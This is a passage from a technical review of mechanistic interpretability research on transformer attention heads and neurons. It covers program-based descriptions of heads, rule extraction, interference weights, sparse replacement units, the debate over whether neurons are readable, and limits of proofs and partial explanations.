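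For each head, they recorded attention patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and put a summary of the largest weights into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. The language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote a function that takes a sentence and returns a full table of attention weights. The function could use standard tools for arithmetic and grammatical analysis, but it had no access to the internal vectors of the model being studied. They then showed the language model the function's best and worst predictions, and it revised the function once. The whole procedure cost about $150.

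Hayes and colleagues scored each program by its overlap with the real pattern:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{t,s}\min(A_{t,s},\hat{A}_{t,s})}{\sum_{t,s}\max(A_{t,s},\hat{A}_{t,s})}$$

Here $A$ is the real pattern and $\hat{A}$ is the predicted one. The score is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no weight. If a fraction $m$ of the attention is in the right place, the score is $m/(2-m)$, so a score of 0.70 means that about 82% of the attention is placed correctly.

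The median score reached 70% in the best case. The paper gives the number of programs both as fewer than 1,000, for the three models other than BERT, and as 1,664, one for each head in all four. It also reports two sets of averages:

| Model | Heads | Program written for the head | Best program in the library, appendix | Best program in the library, main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
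| TinyLlama | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 672 | not tested | not tested | 0.79 |

The programs written for a particular head did much worse than the best program from the whole library, by either set. The best program had been written for a different head in 95.8% of cases in GPT-2 small and 99.9% in TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. It also means the language model's analysis of a given head was almost never the best description available.

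Many of the best programs attend only to the first token, a common attention sink. Such a program can score well while missing all of the head's informative attention. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the first token and 20% on the subject of the sentence. A program that puts all its attention on the first token scores 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, which is close to the averages in the table.

### Replacing heads with programs

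A stronger test is to run the model with the programs in place of the real patterns. Hayes and colleagues did this one head after another, starting with the best-fitting ones, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. With 25% of the heads replaced, perplexity on TinyStories rose by as little as 16%, which corresponds to an increase in loss of about 0.15. In Bushnaq and colleagues' small model, a similar increase was equivalent to undoing nearly three quarters of the training, though the models and texts are too different for a close comparison.

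The researchers also tried two other replacements. Giving heads programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000% by the time 5 to 10% of heads had been replaced. Setting the heads' outputs to zero did less harm, so it is the harder test for the original programs. They did less harm than zeroing at every level of replacement in GPT-2 small and the Llama model. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues infer that the heads they replaced first are largely attention sinks, which the model hardly needs.

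The same problem affects their results on six question-answering benchmarks, where accuracy did not fall significantly until they had replaced 30 to 40% of the heads with programs. They conclude that the programs almost completely capture the functional role of up to that many heads. But deleting the same heads gave nearly the same accuracy until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 small, and about a third in TinyLlama. Over most of that range, accuracy on these benchmarks therefore can't show whether a program describes a head well.

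Zero is also a less suitable replacement for a head's output than the head's average output. A head that always attends to the first token writes nearly the same vector everywhere, so replacing its output with the average would change little. Comparing the programs with average outputs would show how much of their advantage comes from predicting where the head attends. Hayes and colleagues did not report that comparison.

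### What a program for the pattern omits

Even a perfect program would describe only half of a head, because it supplies the attention weights but not what the head writes. In the experiments, the OV circuit and the vectors it reads were still those of the original model. In the indirect object task, one program could describe both L10H7 and the name movers, even though they have opposite effects on the names' scores. By contrast, the maps that Elhelo and Geva read from the weights show what a head writes but not when.

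The programs are also limited because their only input is the sentence. L10H7's attention depends on the word the model is about to predict, which is not in the sentence, so a Python function would have to predict that word itself to reproduce the pattern. To attend from "Ivory" to the right "a", it would have to work out that an earlier head had written something about Zambia at that "a". A short program is more likely to succeed for heads that respond to positions or particular words, as many in early layers do, than for heads that respond to what earlier layers have computed.

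### Rules that cover both circuits

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote rules that describe both where a head attends and what it outputs. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of each head in GPT-2 small. For each output feature they studied, they looked for pairs of input features, one at the attended token and one at the current token, that activate it.

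The simplest rules are skip-grams. One feature in the first layer is active at "then" if "If" occurred earlier. The weights support this rule because the QK circuit gives "If" a high attention score when the current token is "then", and the OV circuit turns "If" into the output feature. With 24,576 input features, there are about 600 million possible pairs. The researchers narrowed these down to 10,000 candidates per output feature and ranked them. They found that around 100 skip-grams describe a majority of the features well. The fit was worse in later layers, which also needed more rules.

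Some features also need absence rules. One such feature is active at "com" after "://", marking the end of a web address, but it is weaker if "twitter" also occurs. The weights show that "twitter" has almost no direct effect on the feature (−0.007, compared with +0.119 for "://"), but it has a higher attention score (0.097, compared with 0.079), so it draws attention away from "://".

Friedman and colleagues found at least one such distractor for most of the features with skip-gram rules. Between 5 and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram also contained its distractor. For first-layer features, they also added copies of the distractor to the beginning of texts, and the feature weakened as they added more. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate a feature most would probably miss these rules, because those texts don't contain the distractor. Luger and colleagues note a similar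 limitation in their own work. They studied one pair of tokens at a time, so they could not see behaviour that depends on competition between several attended tokens.

A few features seem to depend on how many times a token has occurred. One in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" has occurred several times, which no rule about a single pair of tokens can express.

The test was fairly easy. The rules had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most from random texts that did not activate it at all, but did not have to predict how active the feature was. Random texts rarely resemble the activating ones, so a rule that is too broad can still score well.

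Covering a head in this way would also take many rules. At 100 rules for each of 2,048 features, one head would need about 205,000 rules, more than the roughly 197,000 numbers in its four matrices. Some features need fewer rules, though, and a person can read a rule more easily than a weight. The copy suppression account is short because it replaces a table of token pairs with a statement about the table's diagonal, but it leaves about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

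*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* also covers both circuits but describes only the strongest singular directions. It uses a language model to label the top three of each kind for every head in Llama 3.2-1B. One head, L11H25, attends from a second mention of "pumpkin" to words such as "Halloween", and its OV circuit reads directions related to Christmas and Halloween. Removing the one pair of QK directions with holiday labels disrupted this attention. Another pair in the same head responds to places, so "Halloween head" would be an incomplete name. Many of the labels failed completely at predicting which text activates their direction. The paper points out that even a high prediction score doesn't prove much, because earlier work had found plausible labels for random directions.

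Exact programs for both circuits exist for much simpler models. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small transformers into a programming language whose operations mirror attention and MLP layers, then removed every part that the model's answers did not depend on. The models had learned formal tasks such as copying a sequence or finding its most frequent symbol. The method often produced short, readable programs that matched the model on at least 90% of inputs, but only for models that also handled inputs longer than those they were trained on.

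## Whether a whole model can be explained part by part

Even a perfect account of one head would leave the other heads and the MLP layers unexplained. Describing them all might still not explain the model, because an explanation can aim at any of three standards:

1. Every part has a description.
2. The descriptions together reproduce what the model does.
3. They reproduce it by the model's own mechanism and are short enough to understand.

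A list naming every head's role would describe each part, but nobody could use it to compute the model's predictions. A second network trained to imitate the model might reproduce its predictions by a different mechanism. The model's own weights specify the right mechanism, but they are not a short description.

### Understanding a one-layer model

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues discussed whether they "fully understood" a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers. Leaving out position, its logits after the token $t_n$ are

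$$W_U W_E\, t_n \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{s \le n} A^h_{n,s}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_s$$

Every number in this formula has a plain meaning. The product $W_U W_E$ is a table showing how much each token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. Each head adds a similar table for the tokens it attends to, plus a table of attention scores for every pair of tokens. With 50,000 tokens and 12 heads, that makes 25 tables with 62.5 billion entries in total.

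Elhage and colleagues said that understanding this model was like understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. The algorithm was no longer a mystery, but there was far too much detail for anyone to keep in mind. The tables describe every part, reproduce the model and follow its own mechanism, so their only shortcoming is their length.

### Interference weights

Some of that detail may not matter to how the model works either. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) expanded a one-layer transformer that does have an MLP layer. The model has four heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a context of 1,024 positions and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. The Anthropic researchers trained a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts the MLP layer's output from its input, to get units that are easier to interpret than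 the MLP neurons.

They then multiplied the matrices along every path to get "virtual weights", each of which gives the direct effect of one readable unit on another. The sizes of the model and the transcoder determine how many there are:

| Virtual weights | Millions |
|---|---|
| From tokens and positions to logits | 21 |
| From tokens and positions to transcoder features | 21 |
| From features to logits | 17 |
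| From tokens and positions to logits, through the OV circuits | 84 |
| From tokens and positions to features, through the OV circuits | 84 |
| Between pairs of tokens or positions, in the QK circuits | 105 |

The original 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million virtual weights, more than four fifths of which come from the four heads. This expanded version computes the same function as the original, apart from the transcoder's errors.

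Many virtual weights are side effects of the narrow residual stream, because 4,096 token vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 256 dimensions. Suppose training makes token A raise the logit of token X by 2. If the output vector of an unrelated token Y has the same length as X's, and the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.3, then A also raises Y's logit by 0.6, even if Y never follows A. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

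Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still predicts "E" because it combines the scores from three paths. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION", but only "E" scores fairly highly on all three.

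To find such weights systematically, the researchers measured two properties. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the predictions would change without it:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the logits at one position, $p$ is the model's probability for each token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large sample of text. If the weight changes only the logit of one token, by $a$, and that token has probability $p$, the estimate at that position is $\tfrac12 a^2 p(1-p)$. For a weight that adds 3 to the logit of a token with probability 0.00001, the estimate is 0.000045. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3 gives 0.105, which is more than 2,000 times as large. The second property, helpfulness, is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative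 value.

The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to both, and effectiveness was a better one. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and in each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate levels of effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% are still about 50 million weights. The model became much worse when the researchers kept just 1%, which is roughly the number of parameters in the original model. In a second sample, 47.6% of the weights helped on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights could preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that preserving 99% would take 13.6% of the weights. These estimates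 ignore interactions between the removed weights.

Reading the surviving weights one at a time can also mislead. One feature was active at newlines in blocks of code. It depended on the heads' attention to earlier code such as "public", and strong negative weights from other whitespace kept it inactive everywhere except at newlines. Its largest positive direct weights came from positions in the text, but position also reached it through the heads, and the two contributions almost cancelled. Someone who looked only at the direct weights might wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

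So removing interference weights makes the tables cleaner, but they are still long. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same model might look sparse if it were divided into different ones, such as languages or parts of speech. They also think the four heads, which they did not divide, are probably polysemantic.

### Training smaller units to replace the heads

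Three methods try to find better units for attention layers. Each trains many more units than the layer has heads, with only a few active at a time, and each unit writes along a single direction. As Luger and colleagues point out, they differ in where the attention patterns come from:

| Method | Source of the attention pattern | What the method learns |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on attention outputs | The original heads, which have already moved the information | Directions in the layer's output |
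| Multi-token transcoder | A separate mixture of the original heads' patterns for each unit | The mixture, a direction to read and a direction to write |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) | New QK circuits, shared by groups of units | The QK circuits, a direction to read and a direction to write |

An autoencoder feature may combine the outputs of several heads, each with its own pattern, which leaves several QK circuits to explain. Multi-token transcoders, which Jermyn and colleagues used to look for attention superposition, combine the patterns but keep the original ones fixed. Lorsa replaces the whole computation. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained its units to predict a layer's output from the layer's input. Leaving out constants, unit $h$ has the activation

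$$z^h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\,(w_v^h \cdot x_s)$$

and adds $z^h_t\, w_o^h$ to the output if its activation is among the $K$ largest at that position. One number therefore describes how active a unit is, as with a neuron, and it splits neatly into contributions from earlier tokens.

In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replaced the 12 heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replaced the 32 heads in each layer, with 128 active per token. Each replacement has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces.

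Many units were easy to recognise. One did induction only for the word "you" and corresponded about equally to heads L5H0 and L5H7 in Pythia-160M. About a quarter of the units drew on several original heads. He and colleagues also had a language model describe units from each layer and scored the descriptions. In 24 comparisons with autoencoder features, Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the rest.

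Several units can share a task. When Llama-3.1-8B read "36+62=", three units moved information about the first number to the equals sign. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. These units move information about the numbers but don't add them, much as the original heads do in other studies of arithmetic.

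Most of Lorsa's units stayed inactive, a problem it shares with autoencoders trained on attention outputs. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) addresses the low dimensionality of those outputs by starting each group of new units in the directions that an original head uses. Early attempts by He and colleagues to find units linked by Q- or K-composition failed, so they had not recovered the link between previous-token heads and induction heads. Because they replaced one layer at a time, the method cannot find a behaviour that several layers share.

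None of these replacements is exact. He and colleagues found that Lorsa and autoencoders trained on the same layer tend to make large errors on the same tokens and in similar directions, so both may be missing the same part of the computation.

Even a small error can make a model much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into the residual stream usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Explaining a whole circuit would require inserting several. The estimate is old and does not concern attention outputs, but when Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed a model's weights, the result also only matched a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

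### Why one successor map becomes many units

The objection that Luger and colleagues raise to single-direction units, that they split succession and copying into many pieces, applies to all three methods.

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. A head could turn every day into the next by rotating the circle by about 51 degrees, which is a single rule in two dimensions. Two single-direction units could reproduce the rotation exactly, one reading the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. But both would be active on most days, and neither would mean anything alone. With seven units, one per day, only one would need to be active at a time. Training that rewards sparsity therefore favours the seven units, which form a lookup table instead of a rotation.

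Lorsa's units for induction look like entries in such a table. Separate units handle last names, abbreviations, Italian text and the token "ve". Each unit is easy to label, but someone reading the labels would have to notice that the units all follow one rule, and would not know whether the rule extends to words without a unit. Splitting succession in this way makes it harder to understand as a whole, even though each part is easier to describe.

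### Units that are too complex to describe

Researchers could give the units a higher rank, so that a whole successor map fits into one. Luger and colleagues see a further obstacle, which is that a unit with only one job may still need dozens of dimensions, even after researchers separate a head's unrelated jobs and reunite jobs that several heads share.

A transcoder has the same structure as the MLP layer it replaces, and each of its units reads and writes along one direction. Attention has no equally simple replacement. Luger and colleagues suspect that a sum of one-dimensional heads cannot approximate every real head well.

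An induction head has to match every token with its own earlier occurrence, and a QK circuit with one dimension can't do that. With one dimension, the attention score is the query's number multiplied by the key's number, so the largest key gets the highest score for any positive query and the smallest key gets it for any negative query. The head can therefore single out at most two tokens, however many there are.

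If 50,000 tokens were spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, each would match itself best. But its scores with itself and with its nearest neighbour would differ by less than one part in a hundred million, so a useful match needs more dimensions. Results from He and colleagues are consistent with this. They wanted low-dimensional QK circuits for Lorsa, but performance dropped as they reduced the number of dimensions, especially below the number in the original heads. They therefore kept all 64 or 128 dimensions and shared each circuit among the same number of units. Units sharing a circuit sometimes had no clear relation to one another, which makes it less certain that a researcher can understand each one separately.

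The obstacle is more serious if typical units need many dimensions. Luger and colleagues think two to six would be manageable, since researchers have already interpreted features with about that many dimensions. Some units may need nearly as many dimensions as a whole head has. The answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seems to find relevant content to repeat, could be one of these.

A high-rank unit can still have a short description. Literal induction needs many dimensions, but "attend to what followed the current token last time" covers all of them, because the same relation holds for every token. Units are hard to describe when their dimensions follow no common rule, or follow one that nobody has put into words.

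### The case that neurons are already readable

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the search for new units had been largely unnecessary, at least for MLP layers. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

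Much of the essay reinterprets the evidence that made researchers give up on neurons. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer had been easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

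Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which the range of things a neuron detects expands in small steps. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tested these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many "experts", or separate groups of neurons. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. From these descriptions, a language model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy. Its simulations of strong activations undid 73% of the restorable damage from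 removing a neuron. Text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Two other studies reached compatible conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons write instead of what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in texts that otherwise have little in common, some about the password cracker John the Ripper and others about the author of the fourth Gospel. They found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

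They also found that changing a single fact usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons tend to represent related concepts. This suggests that each fact is spread across many neurons, but in a way people can still interpret.

### What the critics of the neuron basis dispute

In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still not understood. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

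Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Someone could know a neuron's main role and still understand little about how thousands of neurons produce an answer together. Tigges and colleagues' simulation result is about removing and repairing a neuron. It does not show how well the model would work if descriptions replaced all its neurons at once, because errors in the descriptions could build up.

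The number of neurons involved also matters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. All four families without mixture-of-experts layers showed the same pattern, although in one of them the number rose only 1.4-fold. Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a clear description, nobody could take in the explanation of a single token without a way to summarise it.

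In the model that Goodfire tested, Tigges and colleagues had left intact an expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai also counted that expert's neurons, Tigges and colleagues' rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together instead lowered the share needed to 12%.

Interference weights would remain even if the neurons were readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that typical models compress extra features into the residual stream but not into the neurons, partly because compression everywhere would create too much noise. If so, the neurons may be free of superposition, but the virtual weights between them still pass through a residual stream that isn't.

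### Whether heads are clean too

The argument for neurons relies on a property that the inside of a head lacks. An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so mixing two neurons together would change what the layer computes. No such function separates the entries of a head's value vector. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$W_O W_V = (W_O R^{-1})(R\,W_V)$$

so a model could rotate or mix all the entries of the value vector and behave exactly as before. An individual entry therefore has no special meaning. Softmax does separate one head from another, because each head has its own attention weights. The natural units of an attention layer are thus whole heads, and these are much larger than neurons.

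Whole heads also seem less likely than neurons to have a single job. The survey of GPT-2 small mentioned earlier estimated that at least 90% of the model's heads are polysemantic, nearly the reverse of Cammarata's figure for neurons. The comparison is loose, since the models and criteria differ. Judgements about heads could also change, as judgements about neurons did. Jobs that look unrelated may turn out to be one broader job, as probably happened with the answer-selection head.

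But measuring line width and joining the two halves of a year don't seem to be parts of a common job. A head can also keep such jobs apart by writing them in different directions, so mixing them causes less interference than it would in a neuron. The evidence from October and November 2026 therefore justifies re-examining heads in newer models, but not yet expecting each head to do only one job.

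### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even if researchers found readable units and a short explanation that reproduces the model, that explanation might not be the only one. For example, the function "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it as "at least one is true, but not both", or as "the first is true and the second is not, or the other way round". Both procedures give the same output for all four possible inputs, so researchers cannot tell from the output alone which one the network uses.

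Looking inside the network should help, but it may not settle the question. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on logical functions like this one and searched exhaustively for explanations using two common strategies. The first is to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret that part. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for its steps in the network's activations.

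Both strategies produced many explanations. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and even a single circuit could be interpreted in more than one way. Incompatible algorithms passed the same causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match several parts of it. A similar problem arises at a larger scale in Llama models, where Nam, Conklin and colleagues found several sets of heads that were each sufficient for the same task.

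One reply is that a tiny network with four inputs offers few ways to tell explanations apart. An explanation of a language model has to hold for far more inputs, and each new kind of text or intervention can rule out alternatives. The description of the boundary heads, for instance, had to fit the weights, predict additional heads and account for what happened when researchers changed the character count. But a larger model also has more parts that could fit an explanation by accident.

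Another reply, which Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss, is that an explanation may not need to be unique. Two explanations that predict the same results for every intervention of interest are equally useful for controlling the model. Control is a reasonable goal, but settling for it gives up the part of the third standard that requires an explanation to identify the one mechanism the model uses.

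### How much can be proved

A mathematical proof would test an explanation more strictly than any sample of text could. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a transformer with a single attention head and a very simple task, outputting the largest of a few numbers. The head does this by attending most to the largest number and copying it.

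When the model's input is four numbers from 0 to 63, running all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy. That proof requires no understanding of the model, and a language model has far too many possible inputs for the method to work. A shorter proof has to use the mechanism, for example by showing that larger numbers always get higher attention scores and that the OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and among proofs of the same kind, a more faithful understanding allowed a better guarantee.

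But the short proofs lost precision because of small leftover terms in the weights with no apparent pattern. Suppose a head's main mechanism puts the right answer 5 points ahead, and 100 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.1. If their signs are random, they usually add up to about 1 or less, and the answer stays right. A proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for all 100 terms counting against the right answer, a total of 10, so it cannot guarantee that answer. Gross and colleagues identify the way such errors compound as a key difficulty for the approach.

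Interference weights would create the same difficulty, because they matter little on average but a guarantee has to cover their worst combination. A similar problem appeared in the adversarial tests of Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition. One can reply that most purposes don't require a guarantee for every input, and that a short explanation with a known average error is still valuable. Such an explanation would be a good approximation, with no guarantee for rare inputs.

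### Settling for partial understanding

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models fully. Instead, it would choose concrete problems in AI safety, try simple methods first, and judge progress by measurable tasks. The team changed direction partly because of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which it had found earlier that year were worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful requests. According to the news report, Nanda considers the work in Cammarata's essay interesting but does not think it significantly changes the big picture.

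The newer work on neurons partly supports the pragmatic approach, since its practical results do not depend on a complete account. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model.

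The main argument against stopping there is that a partial explanation doesn't show what it omits. The rule that one head joins the two halves of every year from 1000 to 1999 looked complete until Luger and colleagues tried the years after 1986. Such a gap is tolerable when the goal is to improve a detector, because a test would show how often the detector fails. It matters more when trying to rule out a hidden behaviour, since the behaviour could be in the part left unexplained.

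Other researchers are trying to make models easier to explain completely by changing how they train them. Turner and colleagues describe work by Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers with nearly all weights set to zero and then isolated a small circuit for each task. The sparser models were less capable but easier to interpret, and making the models larger improved this trade-off. Drori repeated the experiment and found circuits that were small and readable but could misrepresent what the model computes.
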